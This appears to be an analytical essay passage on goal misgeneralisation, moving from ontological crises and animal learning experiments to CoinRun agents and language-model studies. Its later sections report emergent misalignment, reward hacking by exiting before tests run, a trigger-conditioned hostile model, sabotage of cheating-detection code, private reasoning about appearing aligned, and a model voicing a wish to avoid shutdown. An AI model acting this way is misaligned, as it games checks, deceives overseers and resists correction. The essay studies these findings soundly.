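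Byrnes discusses the general problem in *The technical alignment problem* as Goodhart's law. Someone who optimises a measure of what they want will get plenty of whatever the measure captures and less of everything else they value. He illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that earned a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes.

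The agent would not switch to photographs if the least active of the four concepts set the value of a thought. Ana smiling at the camera would still score 1 and an empty room would still score 0, so this function fits the history as well as the sum does. But photographs would score 0, however many there were. The value would also be 0 whenever the sensor concept was inactive. Ana laughing in the garden, out of view of the camera, would therefore be worth nothing to this agent, and it would have a reason to keep her indoors.

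### Rebuilding the world-model

A division can also start to matter when the agent's beliefs change. In an *ontological crisis*, an agent has to rebuild part of its world-model on a new foundation, and its goals may no longer make sense in the new model. Byrnes gives the human example of a religious believer who wants to get into heaven and then concludes that it doesn't exist.

His agent that values doing what its human wants faces a crisis of this kind when it learns that her wants conflict. Suppose she asks for a cigarette after deciding to give up smoking. The agent's old model treated what she asked for, what she craved and what she had decided on as one thing, "what she wants". The agent now distinguishes the three, and its old concept may have referred partially to all of them. Physicists can leave the question of what an old concept referred to to historians, but the agent has to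 decide whether to fetch the cigarette.

Byrnes adds that nobody can predict when such a crisis will come. An agent might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book that converts it to panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. As it adapts its old values to this new view, it might stop valuing human lives above rocks.

Some concepts should survive such changes better than others. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a change of theory shifts what a term refers to only if other suitable referents are close by. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, it contains ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, Jews, Christians and Muslims describe Jerusalem in incompatible ways, but no other city fits their descriptions nearly as well. Where the candidates are close together, a slight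 change of theory may be enough to change the reference.

By this standard, "Ana" is fairly secure. Even if the agent changed its whole theory of human beings, it would find no one else who fitted the concept nearly as well, unless someone built an exact duplicate of her. The value attached to "what Ana wants" and "Ana's wellbeing" is less secure, because each has many close alternatives.

### Translating goals between models

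One early proposal would let an agent carry its goals from one model to another automatically. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers have assigned a utility, a number for how desirable it is, to every state in its original model. The agent then adopts a better model with different states. For each new state s, a map φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

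U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), added up over all old states t

To find φ, a program searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The program compares predictions about where each action leads and what the agent will observe, and does not use the names of the states.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. After ten runs, the best map matched the two ends to the old ends, and the second and fourth positions to the old second and third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third, with probabilities of 0.503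 and 0.496. The right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other position stays at 0, as one would hope.

The same map would have divided the value of a different goal among more than one position. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the fourth of the five would now have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions, and it would take too much computation for large models. The formula also gives two new states the same utility if both correspond with certainty to the same old state. For example, if polite smiles and happy smiles both correspond with certainty to the old state "Ana is cheerful", the agent will value them equally, even if it learns to tell them apart perfectly.

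An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its own inputs, as in Hutter's AIXI, because the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent explains them. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the world.

### Hazard or safeguard

Divided value can be useful. An agent that places a quarter of its value on people has some reason to take them into account, while one that values only the sensor has none. Byrnes points out that humans have developed science and a global economy with a mixture of preferences, only some of which are about future outcomes. He thinks a brain-like AGI might be similar, though nobody yet knows how to arrange the mixture. He also thinks an agent's motivation need not be right in every respect, as long as the agent wants people to stay informed and able to switch it off.

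That condition works differently from a quarter-weight on "human". If the agent adds its values together, enough photographs can outweigh any fixed amount of concern for people. A desire to remain under human control would have to act as a veto, ruling out any plan that violated it, however much the plan offered otherwise. If training produced such a veto and attached it to the right concept, divided value could be a safeguard. But the year of mornings fits a sum and a veto equally well, and it fits a veto attached to the sensor as well as it fits one attached to Ana.

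Dividing value among several concepts does not reliably protect an agent's goals in a crisis. Some of the concepts should survive, but a concept tied closely to the agent's own inputs is among the most likely to survive, and in the smile example that concept is the sensor. Without a veto in the right place, divided value is therefore mainly a hazard. It is easiest to correct early, while "Ana" and "human" still carry some weight and the agent cannot yet make photographs. The designers could then show it photographs and withhold the reward, but at that stage they would see nothing in its behaviour to suggest that they needed to.

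## Experiments in which one training history left several goals open

In Ana's house, her smile, her presence and the detector's report went together by accident. Experimenters can train an animal or a network while deliberately making two features always coincide, then separate the features and see which one the learner follows. This test works only for separable rivals, the mildest of the three grades of the problem, because it needs a situation in which the candidates call for different behavior. No choice a pigeon makes could show whether it responds to triangles or to undetached triangle parts. But the experiments do show how real learners choose between separable rivals that their training left open, and sometimes what influences the choice.

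### A triangle on a red background

*La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes an experiment on two pigeons that the psychologist George Reynolds published in 1961. For three minutes at a time, a key showed a white triangle on a red background, and pecking it brought a reward about once every three minutes. In other three-minute periods, the key showed a white circle on a green background, and pecking it brought nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the rewards and showed each shape on a black background and each colour without a shape. One bird pecked more at the triangle, and the other pecked more at plain red. Neither pecked much at the circle or at green.

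As with the photographs of tanks, two features, here shape and colour, allow four combinations and 16 concepts. Four of the concepts fit the training: triangles, red things, red triangles, and anything either red or triangular. A bird that had learned "red triangles" should have ignored both parts, and one that had learned "either" should have pecked at both. Each bird seems to have learned one of the two simpler concepts, but not the same one. Vila and Monroy note that Reynolds gave no experimental reason for the difference.

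Theories of attention only partly explain this result. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) explain in *Focused and distributed* that theories of animal and human learning agree that attention is usually spread over several features at first and narrows later. But shape and colour predicted the reward equally well in Reynolds's training, so relevance cannot explain why attention settled on one rather than the other.

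Later experimenters who repeated the study got different results. In 1970 and again in 1979, pigeons responded more to colour than to shape. Two of the teams also found that a bird could learn about a feature without pecking at it. Wilkie and Mason (1976) trained pigeons on the combined stimulus, then measured how quickly they learned to tell the stimuli apart by colour or shape alone. They concluded that both features could control the birds' pecking. When Kendall and Mills (1979) placed the unrewarded shape on top of the rewarded colour, the birds pecked less, which should not have happened if they had ignored shape.

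Reynolds's test therefore shows which feature dominated, but it may miss weaker control that the other feature had acquired. Testing whether a chick chooses its companion over a stranger has the same limitation.

Vila and Monroy tried a version with four psychology students, who had 30 seconds to escape from a collapsing Maya temple on a computer screen. The hidden exit lay at the right angle of a triangle, next to a purple glyph. When the students later saw each cue alone, all four relied more on the glyph. In a second experiment, Vila and Monroy changed a physical property of the glyph, and the triangle's geometry had more influence. With so few participants, neither experiment can show much about how people differ. But the reversal suggests that a modest change in one cue's appearance can determine which of two equally good cues a learner uses.

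### The lever and the food tray

A pigeon pecks at red because pecking there has been rewarded, so Reynolds measured what the birds used as a signal, not what they wanted. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) came closer to measuring value in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*. A lit lever slid into a rat's cage for eight seconds, and as soon as it withdrew, a banana-flavoured pellet dropped into a tray. This happened 25 times in each session, regardless of what the rat did.

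The rats came from two lines bred over 20 generations for how much they moved about in an unfamiliar place. Both lines received the same pairings, with ten rats in each group. The more active line came to approach and handle the lever (*sign-tracking*). The less active line went to the tray while the lever was still out (*goal-tracking*). The two habits developed at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both lines. Rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times developed neither habit.

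Flagel and colleagues then tested whether the rats would work for the lever itself. For 40 minutes there was no food, but poking a nose into one of two holes brought the lever back for two seconds. Both lines preferred that hole, the sign-trackers more strongly, though the groups had only nine or ten rats each and the difference between the lines was barely statistically significant. So the lever had some value of its own for both lines and more for the sign-trackers, a difference of degree like the divided credit of the delta rule.

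Breeding contributed part of the inductive bias here, but the split does not depend on it, since some rats from a commercial supplier also became sign-trackers and others goal-trackers. The record of levers and pellets therefore doesn't determine what a rat will find attractive.

The two kinds of rat may not have had the same reward history in the full sense, which includes what an agent was thinking when each reward arrived. A rat that spends eight seconds chewing a lever is probably attending to the lever when the pellet drops. If Byrnes is right that reward reinforces the thought that is active when it arrives, a slight initial interest in the lever could grow with each pellet. The experiment cannot show whether two rats with identical thoughts would have diverged.

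Its measurements of dopamine bear on the update rule. On a popular theory, bursts of this brain chemical carry the prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward predicted. As the lever comes to predict the pellet, the burst should move from the pellet to the lever. This happened in the sign-trackers over six sessions, but in the goal-trackers the pellet kept producing a burst, even though they too had learned that the lever predicted the pellet. These results came from only five rats of each kind, but Flagel and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 rats from the commercial supplier.

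Flagel and colleagues also gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors during the first seven sessions, then tested them without it in the eighth. The goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never had the drug. Those from the sign-tracking line had not learned to approach the lever. The researchers concluded that learning to find a cue desirable requires dopamine, but learning what the cue predicts does not.

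That conclusion is probably too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* describes experiments that used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking. Rats needed D1 dopamine receptors to learn either response, but needed D2 receptors for only one. Even so, the review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* treats the goal-trackers' steady response to the pellet as a problem for any theory on which dopamine carries only prediction error. One way to model the difference is to give every rat two learning systems, one that attaches value directly to cues and one that plans using a model of what follows what, and let the balance vary between rats. Byrnes's simple update rule would then describe some rats better than others.

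One way to test whether a sign-tracker wants the lever for its own sake is to make the food unattractive and see whether the rat still approaches the lever. According to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*, several teams found that this affects sign-trackers less than goal-trackers, but a more recent study disputes this finding. If sign-trackers do keep approaching the lever, it is no longer just a means to food.

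### The coin and the end of the level

Researchers can test a trained network thousands of times and control almost everything it has met. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this control in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which they present as the first experimental demonstration of the problem. The best-known example uses *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

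| Training | Rival goals | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin at the right-hand end of each level | Get the coin; go right | Coin in a random place | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Cheese in the top right corner of a maze | Get the cheese; reach the corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| A yellow diagonal line somewhere in a maze | Find something yellow; find a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials |
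| A maze with twice as many chests as keys, and rewards only for opening chests | Open chests; collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The maze with the yellow line resembles Reynolds's experiment, with networks in place of pigeons. Color and shape predicted the reward equally well during training, and the test separated them. Reynolds's pigeons differed from one another, but the networks consistently chose by color, whatever their random starting values. A shared inductive bias can make a choice predictable even when the rewards leave it open and nobody intended the result.

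How often an agent gets the coin can be misleading, since the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

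When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents were far more likely to go for it in the test. One reward from a stranger might help the agent in Ana's house as much. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had chosen the flaw themselves.

Rewards that logically ruled out a goal were not always enough to stop the agents from relying on the wrong cue. In one variation, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the top right corner. A single reward elsewhere in the region is enough to show that the corner itself is not the goal, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The rewards distinguished the possible goals even more clearly in the game with keys and chests, where only chests brought a reward. Yet the trained agent went out of its way for keys it had no use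 for, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

Underdetermination is therefore only part of the difficulty. A learner can also acquire a goal that conflicts with its rewards, provided that pursuing the goal worked well enough in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent was drawn to keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests, so collecting them gave more frequent signs of progress. Similarly, the learner in the earlier description-length calculation preferred a crude concept of Ana's wellbeing that got two rewards wrong.

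### An actor and a critic that disagree

The agent in *CoinRun* has two parts. The *critic* estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, as Byrnes's value function does. The *actor* chooses what to do, and the critic's estimates guide its training. Langosco and colleagues examined the two parts separately.

The researchers ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Then they replaced the end wall with one the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had usually been. The actor reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although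 the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin.

Adding the new wall also tested the researchers' own interpretation. The agent's behaviour in the ordinary test fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", and anyone who infers a goal from behaviour faces the same problem the learner did. The new test ruled out one candidate, though others may remain.

The question of what this agent valued has two fair answers, depending on whether it is about the actor or the critic. This is not indeterminacy in Quine's sense, because there are discoverable facts about each part. The difficulty comes from assuming that an agent has a single set of values. The distinction between the two parts also matters when applying the result to Byrnes's model. A trained actor of this type does not use the critic to choose its moves. Byrnes's agent does use its value function to choose between plans, so an agent of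 that kind with the same critic might have stopped at the wall.

### Following the partner

In the main example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent could see its rewards while it played, unlike the agents that Langosco and colleagues tested. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, though it might vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow its partner and remember the order.

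Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, skilfully avoiding obstacles but collecting repeated penalties, and scored worse than random movement would have. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. Only the first failure involves a goal, since in the second the agent did not competently pursue anything.

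The agent had never been rewarded for following itself, but following had always led to rewards. Training also included a separate task of predicting where the partner was, which may have made the partner unusually prominent. Unlike most of the examples in both studies, this failure was not designed.

This agent's behavior favors Turner's view, which Cohen disputes, that rewards can shape a goal without becoming the goal. If the agent had been trying to get as much reward as possible, the first penalty should have made it stop following and explore, but it did not. However, Cohen's argument concerns agents that form and test hypotheses about where reward comes from, and nothing suggests that this agent could do either.

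Shah and colleagues describe two smaller agents whose problems concern timing. The first gained a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 when it failed to avoid a monster. Shields protected it but gave no reward. Training games lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so "prefer shields" worked about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained in 100-step games met enough situations without monsters to behave almost exactly like those trained in 200-step games.

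The other agent earned rewards by felling trees, which grew back faster when more of them remained. It never stopped learning. At first it was clumsy, and felling trees as fast as possible and felling them sustainably both required more skill with an axe, so its history fit either goal. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly everything and went a long time with almost no reward before it learned restraint. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it destroyed the forest permanently before it could learn restraint. Yudkowsky's objection to correcting a machine that makes smiley faces is similar, since the mistakes that would distinguish the goals become possible only when the agent can do lasting damage.

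Shah and colleagues call a goal "consistent" with an agent's behaviour if the behaviour can be seen as performing the task well, whether or not the agent represents the goal or wants anything. Their results therefore leave open whether the agent had a concept of its partner, let alone what that concept referred to. They also warn that examples designed to produce failures reveal little about how often they happen in practice.

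### Language models that learned from examples

Language models can show the same pattern without any rewards or changes to their parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers in an expression and then evaluate it. When they gave it 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. All ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever you need" and "ask at least one question before answering".

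*Supervised fine-tuning* does change them. In this method, a model that has already learned to predict an enormous body of text is trained further to imitate sample answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 samples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

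The samples fit both a narrow lesson, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be the sort of assistant that harms people". Questions about dinner parties or history, which the training did not include, can distinguish the two. In a control experiment, the users in the samples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the fine-tuned model showed almost no wider misalignment. In another experiment, the insecure code appeared only when the request contained a special marker. The resulting model was hostile mainly when the marker was present, so testing it without the marker would have made the training look harmless.

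Betley's team surveyed experts beforehand, and they failed to predict the main result. A narrow lesson about code seems the obvious generalisation to most people, so this failure counts against the idea that inductive bias will usually favour whichever generalisation people find natural.

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that a model can learn to give bad advice about medicine alone, but only when they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training samples better than the narrow one for a given amount of change to the model, and it degraded less when the parameters were randomly disturbed. It also had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary text, which suggests that pretraining had already made the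 relevant distinction important.

This is a concrete example for the discussion of simplicity priors. A network trained on many stories about villains presumably already has a variable for them, but has to construct one for "harmful only in medicine." However, the experiments measured how easily the models learned each solution, not how long its description was.

The training samples do not have to be seriously harmful. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand low-stakes examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant exploits how its work is graded, for instance by filling a poem with the words a grader is looking for. The models then gamed new kinds of tasks, and GPT-4.1 also expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. Although the samples showed reward hacking, the models received no rewards in this fine-tuning, so the result is evidence about imitation and not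 about credit assignment.

### The same behaviour under another description

If the users' explanation could change what a model learned from insecure code, designers might be able to choose such explanations deliberately. Two teams published this idea in October 2025 as *inoculation prompting*. The trainer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains the model on the samples, and then removes the instruction.

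Daniel Tan and colleagues showed that adding an instruction to training samples can change what a model learns from the same answers. Their sample answers were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these samples teaches a model both habits. When every sample included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the trained model was then tested without it, the model answered in English but still wrote in capitals. Similar instructions also reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

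Tan and colleagues attribute this to the instruction making the trained behaviour less surprising. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish likely, so the training has little left to correct in the model's general habits. The delta rule works the same way. If the instruction predicts 90 per cent of a behaviour, the remaining error is 0.1 instead of 1, and the first change to the model's other habits is a tenth as large. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, the other team, found that instructions that were better at producing the unwanted behaviour before training also did more to keep it from spreading, which supports this explanation.

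The histories had identical target answers, so they were "the same" only if one leaves out the instruction. But the instruction was part of the situation and presumably affected what was active inside the model, which a log of behaviour alone would not show. Designers of reward learners may likewise be able to influence which concept the reward reinforces by controlling how the agent understands what it is doing, provided it believes the description.

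### Language models that learned from rewards

Shah and colleagues discuss an early and less certain case. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using rewards based on people's preferences, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Perhaps its training questions were mostly innocent, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the rewards themselves taught the model to give it.

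Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) controlled the rewards more directly, training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning with a grader that gave higher scores to incorrect answers. This model too became misaligned on unrelated subjects, and in some of its written reasoning it described taking on a different character. In models fine-tuned on samples, the team found an internal variable that was most active for morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and adjusting it made the misalignment stronger or weaker. Training on a few hundred good samples reversed most of the misalignment.

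In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training. They first trained the model on documents that described ways to cheat. One way was to make a program quit before any test ran, with a signal that the testing software counted as success. They then rewarded the model whenever its programs appeared to pass the tests.

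The model learned to cheat, and its scores on every test of wider misalignment rose at about the same time. When it was asked to help with software to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases, though nobody had rewarded sabotage. About half of its responses to simple questions about its goals involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned, which nobody had rewarded either.

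The cheating resembles the smile detector, since the reward code measured whether tests appeared to pass, while the designers wanted working programs. The other behavior that came with it, such as talking deceptively about its goals, is harder to fit into the table of sensor, smiles, Ana and people, because a model that valued only passing tests would have no obvious reason to do this. The rewards seem to have strengthened something more like "I am an agent that cheats", which includes the cheating but goes well beyond it. Value can thus attach to a concept of the agent itself, which a list of external candidates will miss.

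After Anthropic's standard safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation, the model behaved well in ordinary chats but was often still misaligned on longer tasks with software tools. The rewards in this training fit both the goal "behave well" and the goal "behave well in conversations like these".

Inoculation worked better. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable because it would help them understand the tasks. The model cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward code and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same. But the instructions now allowed cheating, so the rewards may have done less to reinforce a concept like "breaking the rules".

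The figures come from one company's models, and the researchers made cheating more likely by teaching them the tricks and choosing tasks where the tricks worked. The result shows that the broad generalisation can happen with realistic rewards, but not how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it.

### Do these results apply to a brain-like agent?

Byrnes would be cautious about the experiments on language models. He attributes most of these models' abilities to imitation and thinks their later training mainly selects among things they can already do. A language model predicts what a person would write next and then writes it. Brains do not turn predictions into actions so directly. Someone who expects a friend to swear, for example, does not swear as a result. On this view, fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model act like a villain because pretraining had already taught it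 how villains behave and made it ready to imitate them. A brain-like agent would have no such stock of human characters to imitate and would have to acquire its motives from rewards.

Two results give some support to the idea that the direction of generalisation came from human writing. Soligo's team found that the broad solution mattered more in ordinary text, and Wang's team linked misalignment to a variable for questionable characters. The finding that training on bad code leads to praise of tyrants may therefore not apply to a learner that wasn't trained on human writing.

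The more general finding also holds without human text. The *CoinRun* agents learned only from pixels and rewards, had something like a value function, and still ended up pursuing goals their designers had not intended. The rats have a real hypothalamus, brainstem and striatum, and after the same pairings some were attracted to a lever and others to a tray. Byrnes's objection to language models does not apply to either case, though both are imperfect models of a brain-like AGI, because the networks did not plan with a world-model and a rat cannot form most of the concepts that worry designers.

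A brain-like agent would also soon learn about human culture, by living among people or reading what they write, and would form concepts of cheats, villains and loyal helpers. These concepts could then be credited for rewards, whether or not the agent was disposed to imitate anyone. Anthropic's model went from cheating on tests to sabotaging software that might detect the cheating, much like the leap Byrnes expects from an agent that gets away with small violations.

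The two kinds of learner could still generalise that way for different reasons. In Byrnes's story, the agent generalises because rule-breaking has been useful to it. If Anthropic's model had generalised only for that reason, permission to cheat should have made little difference, since cheating earned the same rewards either way. Permission made a large difference, which suggests that the model's understanding of its own conduct contributed to the generalisation. Researchers could test for the same effect in an agent that learned its world-model without human text, by rewarding the same act in two settings that differ only in whether a rule forbids it. If the agent generalised the same way from both, Byrnes's doubt would look well founded for this result.
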